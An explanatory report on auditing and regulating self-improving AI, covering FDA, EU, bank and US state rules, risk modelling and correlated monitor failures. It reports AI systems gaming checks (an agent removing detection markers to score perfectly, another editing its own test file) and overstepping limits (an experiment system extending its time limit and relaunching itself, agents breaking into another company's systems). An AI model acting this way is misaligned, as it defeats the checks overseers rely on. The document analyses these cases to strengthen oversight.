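Access can also be partial. Node 114 couldn't see the function that counted imitated tool calls, but it could remove the markers that function depended on. An auditor who checked only the permissions on that function would have found nothing wrong. The auditor has to find out whether the agent can change anything the check depends on, including its input data.

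A release pipeline that can stop version 1 of a self-improving agent may not stop version 12, even if nobody has changed the pipeline or the agent's permissions. If an auditor tries to release an unapproved change and fails, the test shows that the pipeline can stop someone with the auditor's skills. This is decent evidence for a team of programmers, because their skills don't change much from year to year. For a self-improving agent, the pipeline needs a new test after each large gain in ability, by a person or system at least as good as the new version at getting around it.

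### ISACA's proposal for self-modifying AI

ISACA once told auditors, in its white paper *Auditing Artificial Intelligence*, that they needn't feel obliged to audit AI algorithms and should focus on how companies govern AI. That advice made sense when people did the governing. But in a self-modifying system, the agent may run the tests and approve the changes, so an auditor has to examine the agent to examine the governance.

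In 2025, ISACA published a proposal for auditing autonomous and self-modifying AI. It opens with an imaginary trading system that rewrites part of its own code. ISACA then claims that this is "precisely what stunned OpenAI researchers recently", when their AI "unexpectedly altered its runtime". It gives no source, and the story closely resembles an incident at a different company.

In 2024, the Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, a system that devises machine-learning experiments, runs them and writes papers about the results. Sakana AI reported that when experiments in one run hit a time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. In another run, it edited a script to make it launch itself repeatedly. *The AI Scientist* (2024), the paper about the system, acknowledges that sandboxing was minimal.

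*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of surprising AI behaviour, attributes the time-limit story to Sakana AI and its partners at the University of Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Two of the collection's writers also co-wrote the original paper, so they aren't an independent source, but they should know whose system it was. Unless ISACA meant a different incident, it named the wrong company, possibly because Sakana AI used OpenAI's GPT-4o as one of several models.

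The real incident is also less dramatic than ISACA's version. It is unclear from Sakana AI's account whether the time limit was part of the experiment's code, which the system was meant to edit, or part of the software that supervised it. An auditor would need to know which before deciding how serious the incident was, because extending the limit would be a lazy fix in the first case but would defeat a control in the second.

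ISACA's recommendations don't depend on the anecdote. ISACA advises auditors to define risk scenarios, monitor the system continuously, and track "unpredictability scores" and signs of drift. It also advises them to search the code for whatever triggers self-modification, check that staff know how to escalate a problem, and check compliance with the relevant rules. For controls, it recommends kill switches, detailed logs, quarantine for suspicious changes, and a way to roll the system back to a stable state.

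Some of these measures would help. OpenAI's staff received an alert more than three weeks before they contained the agents that broke into Hugging Face, and a clear escalation procedure might have shortened the delay. Quarantine could keep a doubtful change out of the next version while someone investigates.

The advice on drift is weaker. ISACA doesn't define drift or say how much would be too much, and a self-improving agent is bound to change. Rewriting the layout of all the agent's reports would produce a lot of drift and probably no harm, whereas lowering a pass mark might do harm by changing a single character. Searching the code won't reveal what a retraining run did to the weights. Rollback works only if the company knows which earlier version was sound. If a flaw entered in version 4 and nobody noticed it until version 11, going back to version 10 would not remove it.

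ISACA also doesn't say that the monitors, logs and kill switch must be out of the agent's reach, although their value depends on it. Most of its recommendations are too vague to use as audit criteria. An auditor can't pass or fail a company on "incorporate kill switches and rollback mechanisms". The company could instead claim that its staff can restore any version from the past 90 days within an hour, using accounts that the agent can't use. The auditor could then pick a version at random, ask the staff to restore it, and time them.

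## Rules for systems that change after approval

When a payroll agent changes itself, the company's auditor has to judge whether the new version needs new tests. For medical devices, hiring software and the largest AI models, a law or a regulator's guidance provides the starting point for that judgement. Some of these rules already allow for software that keeps learning after approval.

### Approving changes in advance

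The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most detailed rules of this kind. A manufacturer must normally file a new application before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. That is slow if the manufacturer wants to retrain an AI model every few months, so since December 2022 federal law has allowed a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

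The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) describes a plan with three parts. The first lists the planned changes. The second is the protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against pass marks fixed in advance and release the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. In *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar for manufacturers, officials reduced later decisions to whether the plan described the change and whether the manufacturer followed the plan's methods and met its pass marks.

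One of the hypothetical examples in the FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, since replaced, is a device that monitors the heart signals, blood pressure and blood oxygen of intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, provided that the new version still catches nearly as many real emergencies as the original.

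Suppose the original model catches 90% of emergencies and the plan allows a loss of two percentage points. The retrained model gives far fewer false alarms and catches 89.5% of 3,000 test emergencies. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 88.4% to 90.6%, which is above the 88% minimum, so the plan allows the change. The manufacturer records it, updates the label and releases the new model. With only 300 test emergencies, the interval would extend down to 86%, and the manufacturer could not release the model.

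In the FDA's second scenario, retraining leaves both error rates unchanged, but the manufacturer notices that the model can now predict instability before it starts. The manufacturer wants to advertise this but needs a new application to do so, because the plan has no method for testing predictions.

The second scenario is more instructive for self-improving systems because training aimed at one skill produced another. The rule worked because the manufacturer noticed the new ability and had a commercial reason to declare it. Tests designed for alarms would not have revealed it. A system with a harmful new ability could have met every condition in the plan, and no one might have noticed the ability until it hurt a patient.

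A planned change can also fall outside the plan if the manufacturer doesn't carry it out as the protocol specifies. In another FDA example, a manufacturer retrains ventilator software as planned but has to evaluate it against a different reference standard from the one in its protocol. That change probably needs a new application too.

### A device that writes its own changes

The FDA is willing to consider plans for software to make changes automatically, and it suggests that manufacturers set boundaries on those changes. Several features of the scheme would suit a self-improving system. The manufacturer compares each new version with both the original and the previous one. If it compared each version only with the previous one, and each could be two percentage points worse, ten updates could take the alarm from 90% to 70%. The manufacturer also keeps the test data separate from the training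 data and drops any change that fails.

A change to the plan itself generally needs a new application, so a device can't lower its own pass mark. The overtime agent in the payroll example had no such limit and could edit its own test file.

The FDA recommends that a plan for changes after approval contain "only a limited number of modifications that are specific", each linked to a test. A system like AlphaEvolve might meet this recommendation when its task is to make a program faster without changing the answers. One of the FDA's examples is similar, a 20% gain in image-processing speed with no loss of accuracy. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not have listed its changes in advance, because its agents generated them during the run.

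The manufacturer could instead describe changes by their results and ask permission for any edit that raises the system's test score. The plan would then be only as reliable as the tests. Node 114, the agent that removed its detection markers, had a perfect score and would have met this condition.

The FDA has begun to ask how it should regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper recognises that such a device can change through its underlying model, prompts, guardrails or coordinating logic, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026). The agency is considering a competence assessment like the one for doctors, and may accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterwards. That might suit a device whose changes nobody can list in advance, but some faults would be discovered only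 during use. The paper sets no policy, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses.

### Substantial modification in the EU

The European Union's AI Act (2024) rests on the same idea. Before selling a high-risk system, such as software that screens job applicants, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The provider must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", which Article 3 defines as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Under Article 43, changes to a system that keeps learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

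Suppose a provider plans to retrain its screening tool every month and sets a limit on how far its selection rates for men and women may differ. A retrained version within that limit needs no new assessment. If retraining caused the tool to penalize employment gaps, and so reject people who had been ill, the change would fall outside the plan, and the provider would have to decide whether the change affected compliance. For most hiring software, the provider also carries out the conformity assessment itself, so no outsider has to examine that decision when it is made.

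The Act's one requirement aimed directly at feedback is in Article 15, which requires providers of systems that keep learning to reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A flaw can pass from one version of a system to the next in a similar way, but the article covers only biased outputs. Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after sale and design them so that people can oversee and stop them.

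Both the FDA and the EU require the developer to foresee the changes. That is reasonable when engineers know what they will retrain and why. But a self-improving system is valuable partly because it finds changes its developers did not think of, and the better it gets at this, the less of its behaviour a plan will still cover months later. The developer can write a narrow plan, which stops the system from making its most original changes, or a broad one, which leaves the tests as the main check on changes.

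### Standards for managing the organisation

Other standards apply more to the organisation than to the product. The AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is voluntary. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is also voluntary, but an outside body can certify that a company follows it. American bank regulators have their own guidance on "model risk", the risk of losing money through decisions based on a model's output.

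| Standard | Monitoring | Repeat assessment | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework (2023) | Watch how the system behaves in use | Test throughout the system's life, with no fixed interval | Define people's roles and keep the ability to intervene or shut the system down |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Decide what to measure, how and when | Reassess risks at planned intervals or when significant changes occur | Assign responsibilities, with regular review by senior managers |
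| US bank guidance SR 26-2 (2026) | Check whether the model still performs as expected when conditions change | Validate, generally before first use, then at a frequency that reflects the model's use and changes | Have independent experts challenge the model, with enough standing to get it changed |

None of these requires the organisation to list its changes in advance, so a self-improving system could in principle comply with all three. But each needs somebody to recognise an important change. Under ISO/IEC 42001, the company that runs the overtime agent would have to decide which of its 250 monthly edits were significant. If it let the agent decide, a flaw in the agent's judgement could hide the edits that most needed attention. A certificate would show that the company had a process for managing AI risks, but not that version 12 of the agent was sound.

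An article in the National Law Review identifies three assumptions behind the NIST framework: overseers understand the system, tests reveal how it will behave in use, and a person can intervene while it still matters. The article argues that AI agents already weaken the first two because they may act in unexpected ways or behave differently when observed. RSI weakens the third because the current system may make the most important decisions about its successor. This applies most strongly to autonomous RSI. Where people still approve every training run, they can intervene, though they may not know enough to see why they should.

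### What replaced SR 11-7

In 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued SR 11-7, guidance on model risk that advised American banks to review their models at least once a year. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

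The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* drops the annual minimum and bases the timing of validation partly on how often and how much a model changes. This is a better rule for fast-changing systems if banks validate more often as the changes speed up. But the guidance has no enforceable standards, and a bank may use a model before validation if it has an urgent need and takes extra care.

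One of the strongest checks in the guidance compares a model's predictions with what happened. Suppose a bank's credit model retrains itself every month, and the bank needs a year to see which borrowers default. By the time the bank can judge January's version, it is using the thirteenth. The result is still useful if the two versions are similar, but it tells the bank much less about the current version if retraining has changed how the model assesses borrowers.

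That credit model falls within the guidance if it uses ordinary statistics or machine learning. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". If the bank replaced the model with a language-model agent that rewrote its own lending instructions, the guidance would no longer apply, even though the system would be harder to validate.

Despite the exclusion, the general expectations for how banks manage risk still cover the agent, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including agents, but that request was still only planned in July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Regulators may be right not to apply rules for credit scores to agents, but for now each bank has to work out how often to revalidate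 a system that changes itself.

### State laws for the largest AI models

Three American states require large developers of the most capable AI models to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, under California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Each developer chooses most of the safeguards itself.

In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, Dean Ball defends developers' freedom to write their own frameworks because he doubts that officials could design good technical standards for such a new field. He is more troubled that California and New York have no way to verify whether developers follow those frameworks. He compares this to requiring Walmart to publish its accounts without anyone auditing them.

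Illinois has since passed a law requiring large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only ask developers to describe how they use outside assessors, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls "a self-described policy commitment". The Illinois auditor must have expertise in the safety of frontier models and no financial conflict of interest. The public gets a summary of the findings and a redacted report, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

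According to DLA Piper (2026), the auditor reports on whether the developer complied, how it could improve and how well its internal controls work. The auditor mainly checks the developer's conduct against the developer's own framework. If that framework doesn't cover agents that edit their own scaffolds, the developer can allow such edits without violating it.

The framework can also change during the year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must review it at least annually and publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. An auditor would have to match each decision to the framework in force at the time. The overtime agent's auditor had a similar problem when the meaning of "pass" changed between January and December, but here the developer at least has to publish and explain the change.

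### Models that never leave the laboratory

These laws partly cover models that companies use only internally, which matters because a self-improving system could do most of its work before any customer sees it. Ball notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act both cover catastrophic risks "resulting from internal use". Illinois requires large developers to describe in their frameworks how they review risks before deployment or "extensive internal use", according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that they must also send a state agency summaries of their assessments of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule.

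Internal models get less public scrutiny than deployed ones. Illinois requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new or "substantially modified" model. The main model behind the Hugging Face intrusion was an internal prototype, so such a rule would not have required a public report on it. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's pace, a system could go through more than 500 rounds of changes between quarterly summaries. Sarma and colleagues warn that research agents inside laboratories already have insiders' access to sensitive code, data and models, and that someone who compromised such an agent could subtly influence future AI systems.

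Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe one has occurred. That deadline could have helped after the Hugging Face intrusion, if the event met the legal definition. But more than three weeks passed between OpenAI's alert and containment, so lawyers could have argued about when the 72 hours began.

These laws may also miss changes to the scaffold. They define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and put the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. An agent that rewrites only its tools and prompts adds nothing to the training total. Its changes might greatly increase what the model can do without anyone calling the model "substantially modified", a phrase that California's law also uses but doesn't define. A careful framework could still cover such changes, since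 it is supposed to deal with the risks of using the model.

More efficient training could bring some models below the threshold. If efficiency triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a model that takes 2.5 × 10^26 operations to train today would take about 0.8 × 10^26 a year later. Still, analysts expect about 30 models above the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

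### A year of releases in one audit

Anthropic released at least 12 models from October 2025 to September 2026, which gives an idea of what an annual audit would have to cover. They include Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and 5.5, six versions of Opus (4.5, 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5), Mythos Preview, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Some went only to selected customers at first, and some may be earlier models with further training. The count excludes internal prototypes and Mythos 5, which shares a system card with Fable 5.

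An auditor who examined three of the 12 in depth would have to rely on the company's records for the other nine. Those records could show that someone had carried out each required assessment, but they would be weaker evidence that the assessments had found what mattered. An annual audit might also have discovered the training error that exposed some of Claude's reasoning to the reward function, but quite possibly only after the error had affected all three models.

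The number of new models per audit could rise. Ball estimates that new models used to come every six to nine months and now come every three to four. He thinks even a modest acceleration from automated research could bring noticeably better ones every month or two. By his figures, an annual audit would once have covered one or two generations, would now cover three or four, and could soon cover six to 12. Anthropic's 12 include models of different sizes, so they aren't 12 successive generations. If the company keeps releasing about one a month, it will add another 15 before the Illinois requirement takes effect.

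### Responsibility, records and amendment

These rules can do a lot of good even when no one can predict how a system will change. The article in the National Law Review compares AI developers to broker-dealers, who must name the people who supervise their automated trading systems and can't escape liability by blaming the software. A developer could likewise put a senior person in charge of each highly autonomous system, with the authority to pause it. That person would have a strong reason to look for dangerous changes, even without being able to foresee them all. Similarly, the Illinois auditor will examine the developer's internal controls, including how it designates and empowers senior staff.

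Without old versions, test results and dated approvals, nobody can work out when a flaw entered the system. Under FDA rules, a device that departs from its authorised plan is generally "adulterated and misbranded", which can lead to seizure or an injunction. Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel, with monthly updates to the employee who reported a problem and quarterly summaries for directors and officers. A direct route to the directors might have helped at OpenAI, where staff saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

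Governments can also correct rules that turn out badly, though sometimes slowly. The FDA proposed change control plans in April 2019 and issued its final guidance for AI devices in December 2024. Bank regulators took 15 years to replace SR 11-7, and their new guidance leaves out the systems that change most. Illinois moved faster. Early in 2026, Ball complained that nobody verified whether developers followed their frameworks. By July the state had passed its audit law, and the first audits are due in 2028.

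## Why risk estimates go wrong when the system improves itself

Many AI rules require companies to assess their risks but let them choose the method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, finds no agreement on the best method. A company with a self-improving system will therefore probably start with the kind of risk model it already uses.

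In a conventional risk model, an analyst lists the events that could cause a loss, estimates how often each happens and what it would cost, subtracts the effect of controls, compares the remainder with what the company will tolerate, and reviews the result a year later. Suppose the payroll company expects to lose $12,000 a year, after controls, to false claims paid by its overtime agent. The company tolerates $20,000, so it accepts the risk until next January's review.

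The list of events may go out of date first. For example, the tool that the agent built in May saved salaries to a shared folder, a privacy risk that nobody had listed in January. Jackson and colleagues report a concern, raised at the workshop, that many AI risk models cover too few of the possible events to give more than a lower bound. A lower bound can help an analyst rank the listed risks, but it can't show that the total is tolerable. If the listed events add up to $12,000, the true figure could still be above $20,000.

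### Heat maps, FAIR and value at risk

The simplest risk model is a heat map, a grid with likelihood on one side and impact on the other, usually coloured from green to red. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes how the British government uses one in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. The squares are broad, so if one covers everything from a 1% to a 5% chance a year, a risk can grow almost fivefold without changing colour. The map also plots each risk separately, so it doesn't show that a single flaw in an agent could cause several events at once.

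Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) expresses cybersecurity risk in money. The analyst estimates ranges for how often someone attempts an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much a successful attack costs. A computer then draws thousands of random combinations from those ranges to show how yearly losses might vary. This is more informative than a coloured square on a risk matrix, but Jackson and colleagues point out that such methods were designed for human attackers, whose abilities are fairly stable.

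Analysts often treat the inputs to a risk estimate as independent. Suppose an AI agent has to complete four steps to break into a system and has a 50% chance at each. Its overall chance is 0.5^4, or about 6%. The next version succeeds 80% of the time at the first step, so the analyst updates that number and gets 10%. But Jackson and colleagues observe that AI capabilities tend to rise together. If the new version is also at 80% on the other three steps, its overall chance is actually about 41%. Analysts can model these links, but the work grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs form 10 pairs, and ten inputs form 45.

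Banks use value at risk to estimate how much they could lose. If a portfolio has a one-day 95% value at risk of $1 million, there is a 95% chance that it will lose no more than $1 million in a day. The figure doesn't show how much the portfolio could lose on the other 5% of days, which might be $1.1 million or everything. A related measure, expected shortfall, averages the losses on those worst days, which requires data about them. A year has about 250 trading days, so only 12 or 13 fall in the worst 5%. If a trading agent retrains itself every month, each version has about one such day, which is far too little data to show how much the current version could lose.

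### A hazard that rises during the year

All three methods assume stationarity when the analyst takes frequencies from the past. Suppose a self-improving system has a 0.1% chance of causing a serious accident in its first month. If this monthly hazard stays constant, the risk over a year is 1 − 0.999^12, or about 1.2%. If the hazard doubles every four months, it reaches almost 0.7% in the twelfth month, and the year's risk is about 3.6%. The second year's risk would then be about 26%, compared with 1.2% at a constant hazard.

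A first year without an accident would hardly help the analyst tell these cases apart, because the chance of one is 98.8% with the constant hazard and 96.4% with the rising one. The analyst would need other evidence that the hazard was rising, such as near misses or tests of what the system can do.

More frequent reviews would help if the analyst had such a sign. If reviews were annual, a monthly risk estimate that was right in the first month would be too low by a factor of almost seven in the twelfth. With quarterly reviews, the hazard would never exceed the estimate by more than about 40%. But if the hazard doubled every month, even a quarterly estimate would be too low by a factor of four before the next review.

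The doubling of the hazard is an assumption. Making a system more capable gives it more ways to do harm, but it might also help developers find flaws and build better safeguards. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a gap between what AI can do and what people can control, but they caution that a widening gap is not a probability of catastrophe. The safeguards may have started with plenty of margin, and there is no agreed unit for measuring either capability or control.

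In Gan's (2026) economic model, presented in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the hazard rises with capability and falls as safety research accumulates. Gan uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which AI goes from fully automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control along the way. Both figures are the group's judgements rather than measurements.

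*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses the same 75% and places three quarters of the cumulative hazard in the last three months. Over 18 months, that means about a 2% chance of catastrophe in each of the first 15 months and 29% in each of the last three. An annual review in month 12 would come before most of the danger, and an analyst who extrapolated from the first year would badly underestimate the later risk. The timing of the risk matters more here than the percentages, which rest on the same judgements.

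Gan also separates two sources of danger that an ordinary risk model would combine. State hazard builds up while a system of a given ability is running. Step hazard comes from each gain in ability, because nobody yet knows how the stronger system will behave. Suppose the step hazard is 0.1% for a gain of a certain size. Twelve such gains in a year would add a risk of about 1.2%, while 120 would add about 11%. A model based only on elapsed time would give both years the same risk. Unless people use the extra time to make the systems safer, spreading the same gains over more months would increase the total risk, because it adds state hazard and leaves the step hazard unchanged.

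### Comparing a guess with a limit

The AI Futures Project has proposed that no AI company should incur more than a 1% existential risk per month, as judged by outside assessors. To apply this limit, the assessors would have to estimate the hazard and how much safety research reduces it. Gan notes that nobody has measured that reduction.

Whether a laboratory meets a risk limit can depend on a guess about how productive its safety research will be. In Gan's scenario, the final model's hazard would be 57 times the limit without further safety research, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. The scenario allows 30 months for this before a rival could catch up. If the laboratory used all its computing power for the research and each halving took 2.9 months, the work would take about 17 months. If the research were half as productive, it would take about 34 months, which is too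 long to meet the limit in time.

A numerical limit can still be useful, because the company has to state its estimate and others can challenge it. But assessors who reported a hazard of 0.9% against a limit of 1% would be claiming far more precision than they could have.

### Controls that fail together

Analysts often calculate residual risk by multiplying the failure rates of separate controls, which is valid only if the controls fail independently. For example, if two controls each fail to stop 1% of dangerous changes and their failures are independent, both will fail on 0.01% of those changes, or one in 10,000.

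Now suppose that a tenth of each control's failures have a cause that makes both controls fail. This shared cause makes them fail together 0.1% of the time, and their remaining failures coincide 0.9% × 0.9% of the time, or about 0.008%. In total, both controls fail together about 0.11% of the time, about eleven times as often as before. This calculation is a simple form of the beta-factor model, in which beta is the fraction of failures with a shared cause. Engineers call these common-cause failures, and Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that they can defeat the purpose of having a backup.

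| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that both controls fail | Compared with independent controls |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.01% | 1 time |
| 10% | 0.11% | 11 times |
| 50% | 0.50% | 50 times |
| 100% | 1% | 100 times |

Adding more controls of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. If 10% of each control's failures come from a shared cause, a third control would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.11% to 0.10%, because the shared cause defeats that control too.

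A laboratory might have version 6 of a model build version 7, a second copy of version 6 test it, and a third monitor it in use, and count these as three safeguards. If each safeguard independently misses 1% of dangerous flaws, only one flaw in a million gets past all three. But if a tenth of each safeguard's misses are flaws that version 6 can't recognise, all three copies miss those same flaws, and about one in a thousand gets through. The risk is then a thousand times higher than the laboratory estimated, even though each safeguard still misses only 1% of dangerous flaws.

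AI systems may also fail in more similar ways as they improve. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared the mistakes of many language models and found that more capable models made more similar ones, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. The evidence comes from answers to test questions, which may not predict how models fail as safety monitors. If the pattern does carry over, improving each control could still raise the chance that they all fail together. Suppose each of two controls improves from a 1% failure rate to 0.5%, but the fraction of failures with a shared cause rises from 10% to 40%. The chance that both fail rises from 0.11% to 0.20%.

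Using a monitor from another company should reduce the shared fraction, but probably not to zero. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026), a proposal for having several models approve changes to computer infrastructure, points out that different model families may have learned from the same sources. It recommends measuring how often each pair of models fails together and choosing approvers accordingly. An analyst could then use that measurement instead of assuming independence, but would need to repeat it whenever either model changed.

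A laboratory that finds the same flaw in several versions also has to work out how it got there. Gong and colleagues observe that similar failures in related systems don't prove that one system passed the flaw to another, since both could have picked it up from the same source. The remedy depends on the cause, because deleting a bad instruction from version 6 won't help version 7 if both versions learned the behaviour from the same training data.

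### Events with no record

Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods. Jackson and colleagues point out that nobody can do this for AI catastrophes, because the events the models are meant to predict haven't happened, and waiting for them would defeat the purpose of predicting them.

A record without accidents also supports much weaker claims than people may expect. To be 95% confident that a constant monthly hazard is below 0.1%, an analyst would need about 3,000 months (250 years) without an accident. A developer could instead run 3,000 copies of a system for one month. But if the copies share a flaw that appears only in unusual circumstances, they could all pass because none encountered those circumstances, and the test would provide much less evidence than 3,000 independent trials. The result would also apply only to the version tested.

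Analysts who lack data usually turn to experts. They might ask ten specialists separately for a probability, show them one another's reasons and then combine their revised answers. This is better than an unexplained guess, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that the method's limits for advanced AI have not been studied enough. Experts also need past cases to calibrate their judgement. Someone who has seen 50 data breaches can say something useful about the next one, but nobody has seen an AI system take over the design of its successors.

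Suitable experts are scarce, so some researchers have asked language models to estimate risks instead. Jackson and colleagues see promise in this but warn that it is circular, because the estimates come from the same kind of system that is being assessed. This problem would be worse in a self-improving system. If version 6 built version 7 and also estimated its risk, an error in version 6's judgement could affect both the new version and the estimate that allowed the laboratory to use it.

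### Losses that end the series

Suppose a company worth $100 million faces two risks. Small thefts cost it about $1 million every year, and a disaster with a 1% annual chance would cost it the full $100 million. The expected loss from each is $1 million a year. The company can budget for the thefts, because good and bad years roughly cancel out. It can't budget for the disaster, because it would have no good years afterward to make up the loss.

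An insurer covering 1,000 such companies could still use the average. If the disasters were independent, it would expect about ten a year and could charge each company a little over $1 million. Nobody can pool the risk of human extinction or a permanent loss of control, because there is only one humanity. An analyst can still multiply the probability by a very large loss, but the result isn't a yearly cost that anyone could pay.

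Many serious accidents would not be permanent catastrophes. Sienicki and Sienicki insist on separate evidence for each step from an AI failure to a permanent catastrophe, including evidence that people could not recover. A long power cut across a continent would be terrible, but it wouldn't show that extinction was close. Expected losses are still meaningful for such accidents if analysts can estimate how often they happen.

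Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a loss that might not happen on any particular date. People could hand over one decision after another to AI systems until they no longer had a realistic way to take control back. A frequency model counts events, but each handover might look too small to include.

### Conitzer's missing framework

In his November 2026 paper, Conitzer argues that people lack a clear framework even for thinking about the likely outcomes of RSI. The working group he joined filled a spreadsheet with conditions for going ahead, ranging from fixing cybersecurity holes to making sure the AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the conditions varied so much because people had different outcomes in mind.

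Recursive self-improvement might stall after producing somewhat better AI. If it accelerated instead, Conitzer sees three possible levels. At the first, AI would be a much stronger version of today's, better at hacking and proving theorems but still largely confined to computers. At the second, it would act directly in the physical world, for example by running factories of robots, but people could still follow its reasoning. At the third, it would understand the world in ways that people couldn't grasp, so they could offer it little useful guidance even if it asked.

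These levels call for different precautions. Better cybersecurity would help a lot at the first level but perhaps very little at the third. An analyst who doesn't know which level to plan for can't complete the list of events, let alone assign probabilities to them.

One working group is weak evidence that nobody has a good framework, and Conitzer says only that he isn't sure who has thought the matter through. A company can also estimate nearer-term risks without knowing how recursive self-improvement would end. For example, analysts can study how OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. But an estimate based on such incidents would leave out the outcomes that worry Conitzer most.

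Conitzer also asks how two companies or countries should decide whether to start RSI when each knows that the other faces the same choice. Starting gives a player a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to each player. In one version of the game, the damage adds up, so each player loses 2r if both start. In the other, a second RSI process adds no damage, perhaps because such processes are either all disastrous or all safe.

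| Damage r | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Both start, and each gains 0.5 | Both start, and each gains 0.75 |
| 0.75 | Both start, and each loses 0.5 | Both start, and each gains 0.25 |
| 1.5 | Neither starts | Both start and each loses 0.5, or neither starts |

When r is 0.75 and the damage from the two players adds up, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the rival does, starting brings a player a benefit of 1 and an extra 0.75 of damage, so both start. Each then suffers 1.5 of damage for a benefit of 1, and both would have been better off if neither had started.

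When r is 1.5 and a second process adds no damage, a player's best choice depends on whether the rival has already started. If so, the damage will happen anyway, so the player may as well start too and take the benefit. Otherwise, starting would be foolish. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be highly flammable. If one insists on lighting candles, the other gains nothing by sitting in the dark, but both would prefer a house without candles. He thinks they could end up with candles mainly out of habit, and that they ought to be able to agree on the safer choice.

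This deliberately simple game treats the start of RSI as a single decision, gives both players the same damage, and ignores any benefit from a rival's success. Even so, the right choice in it depends heavily on the risk estimate. If the damage adds up, raising r from 0.25 to 0.75 turns a race that benefits both players into one that harms both, and raising it to 1.5 removes the reason to race. The right choice also depends on whether two laboratories' systems would fail for the same reason. Conitzer expects the truth to lie between his two versions, but nobody knows where, or how large r is.

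### What nuclear engineers and insurers have

Some industries have long modelled disasters that are rare or have never happened. The American Reactor Safety Study estimated the risk of catastrophic reactor accidents in 1975, four years before the accident at Three Mile Island. It combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a fault, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches according to whether each safety system works. A fault tree starts with a failure, such as a loss of emergency cooling, and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. If a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails one time in 1,000, both should happen together about once in a million years.

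Engineers can usefully estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened if they know enough about its parts. For a reactor, they can calculate how fast the core heats up without water and look up how often pumps of a certain type fail. They can also draw on a database of common-cause failures at commercial nuclear plants, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission maintains with the Idaho National Laboratory. A reactor keeps the same basic design for decades and can't redesign itself between inspections.

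Touzet and colleagues point out that no theory predicts an AI model's behaviour the way physics predicts a reactor's, and that a model doesn't consist of components that engineers can evaluate independently. Developers can test how often version 6 of a model refuses a dangerous request, but they can't remove the part responsible, measure its failure rate and install it in version 7.

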